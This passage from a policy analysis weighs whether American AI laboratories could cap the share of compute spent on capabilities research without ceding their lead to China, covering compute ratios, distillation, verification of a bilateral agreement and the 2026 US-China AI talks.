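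### Why the ratios differ

ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This is compatible with the nine-to-one ratio, which compares whole countries and includes chips that belong to companies with no frontier laboratory. The Institute's estimate covers only the laboratories and includes chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If both figures are right, leading laboratories have a larger share of the compute in the United States than in China.

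AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. It expected little change through 2027. This conflicts with Parrack's ratio of nine to one, since both compare countries. Different ways of counting smuggled chips, or of converting weaker Chinese chips to a common unit, could explain some of the gap.

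The choice of ratio largely determines whether American laboratories could adopt a strict cap without falling behind Chinese ones. The table assumes that American laboratories cut capabilities research from 66% of their compute to 15%, while Chinese laboratories stay at 66%.

| Comparison | US compute relative to China's | US research compute relative to China's under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | 3.5 | 0.8 |
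| Countries, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5 | 1.1 |
| Countries, 2026 (Parrack) | 9 | 2.0 |
| Top laboratories (Institute for Progress) | 16 | 3.6 |

At 3.5 to one, Parrack's own estimate for individual laboratories, a 15% cap would leave the American laboratory with less research compute than its Chinese counterpart, so a cap of about 19% fits that estimate better. At 16 to one, the American laboratories would keep a comfortable advantage.

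### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the amount of compute China can concentrate in one laboratory matters, whatever the national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs at the time, which used about 100,000 chips each.

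Suppose China put half its compute into a single research programme, and an American laboratory had a quarter of all US compute. With China's total again set at 1, the Chinese programme would have 0.5 and the American laboratory 2.25. Under a 15% cap, the American laboratory could use only 0.34 for research, so the Chinese programme would have about 1.5 times as much. A cap of 22% would make them equal. A government could include a clause in the law raising the cap if China began to pool its chips, provided the government could find out in time.

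Export controls could also fail while the cap was in force, though officials and analysts disagree about how likely this is. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, partly because of the controls. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports an expert's view that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and notes leaky enforcement and smuggling. American policy could change too. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If those sales doubled China's compute while America's stayed the same, America's advantage would fall from nine to one to 4.5 to one, and a 15% cap would leave the two countries with about equal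 research compute.

The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in a September discussion on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies in both countries can keep their best models private for months, so American officials might not notice that China had caught up until long after it happened. Parrack's point about running nine times as many copies is reassuring if the two countries' models are about equal, but much less so if China's are considerably better.

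### Measuring the lead in months

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The shorter estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI uses public release dates, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months for models that American companies have finished but not released.

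The longer figure starts from the 16-fold difference in compute. The Institute for Progress uses past trends to convert this difference into a lead of about 13 months, then estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the broader word "drafting", as when a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another, because Chinese laboratories also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets and cheaper datasets.

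The formula for recovery time also gives about 13 months. If chips quadruple and efficiency triples every year, a 16-fold gap takes ln(16)/ln(12), or 1.12 years, to close. At the same rates, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% loses about seven months. The American lead without drafting would shrink from 13 months to six, and if drafting still let China recover half of that, China would be about three months behind. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

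But if the cap also slowed the discovery of better methods and caused a full year's delay, as Larsen and Dean estimate, only about one of the 13 months would remain. Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of US companies holding back finished models for six more months. If following American models saves China six months, the gap between the countries might hardly change.

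Better protection against distillation would reduce the disadvantages of a cap. Anthropic has early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other safeguards, cut the data distillers could harvest by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around these measures. Users can also still see a coding agent's actions, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories have copied most in coding. This is a particular problem for a research cap because so much AI research is programming.

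### The case against spending the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Amodei also opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Unlike officials who oppose new limits, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

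A few months could matter much more if automated research starts to accelerate. If two laboratories go through the acceleration in the Jones-style example six months apart, the leader's algorithms are 2.6 times as efficient as the follower's after six months and 4.9 times as efficient after a year. An early six-month delay from an American cap could therefore grow into a very large gap that the follower might be unable to close.

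This is a serious argument for keeping the lead, but it depends on the leading laboratory controlling its systems and keeping its methods secret. If it can do neither, arriving first is worth much less. An essay in Lawfare rejects the wider assumption that any American self-restraint gives China an advantage. The calculations above suggest that the United States probably wouldn't lose its lead under a moderate cap, but might under a 15% cap held for years without any response from China.

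### What an agreement would need

If China also slowed down, the United States could keep a strict cap for longer. Anthropic argues that the United States has the best chance of engaging China on safety if it first defends its compute advantage. But the chip controls that protect this advantage also make Chinese officials suspicious. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

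Negotiators would first have to agree whether to cap the share of compute each country uses for capabilities research or the absolute amount. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of nine million H100 chips and China has one million. If each may use 15%, the United States gets 1.35 million and China gets 150,000, which would preserve the American advantage. If each gets 150,000, the United States could use less than 2% of its compute for such research. Neither government would like the other's preferred rule, so they would probably have to compromise. A cap on shares would also give both countries a reason to buy more chips.

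Countries agreeing to a cap would also need a common unit of compute for Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones. Under a fixed limit, any error in the conversion changes how much research a country can do. Under a cap on the share of compute used for research, the error cancels out if a country uses the same mix of chips for everything. But if China did its research on Nvidia chips and served customers with domestic ones, overrating the domestic chips would make its research share look smaller than it was.

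Each side would then have to let the other inspect it. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The company suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can watch a country destroy its missiles, but the chips under a research cap keep running and can return to research within days. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and methods for checking this without trusting the other side are still at an early stage. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

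The agreement would also need a planned response to cheating. Suppose a country secretly raised capabilities research from 15% of its compute to 66%, and inspectors took three months to notice. By Greenblatt's rule, it would do three months of full-speed research in that time instead of about one and a half. The other country could then raise its own share just as quickly. A six-week gain might be tolerable in an ordinary year, but not during an intelligence explosion. Instead of leaving the agreement, the other country could match the cheater's actual share until it came back under the limit. This milder response would also reduce the temptation to act on a false alarm.

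### The US-China talks

Talks between the American and Chinese governments had not reached any of this by early December 2026. At their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, the Los Angeles Times reports. That November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

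Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said, before the next U.S.-China meeting in Washington in September, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The two governments then announced that their AI dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with another meeting in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

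Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Building such a system would give officials some practice in collecting sensitive information from laboratories, which a compute agreement would also require.

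Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new limits on renting chips. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Bessent reported an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

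None of these public accounts mentions a limit on research compute. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
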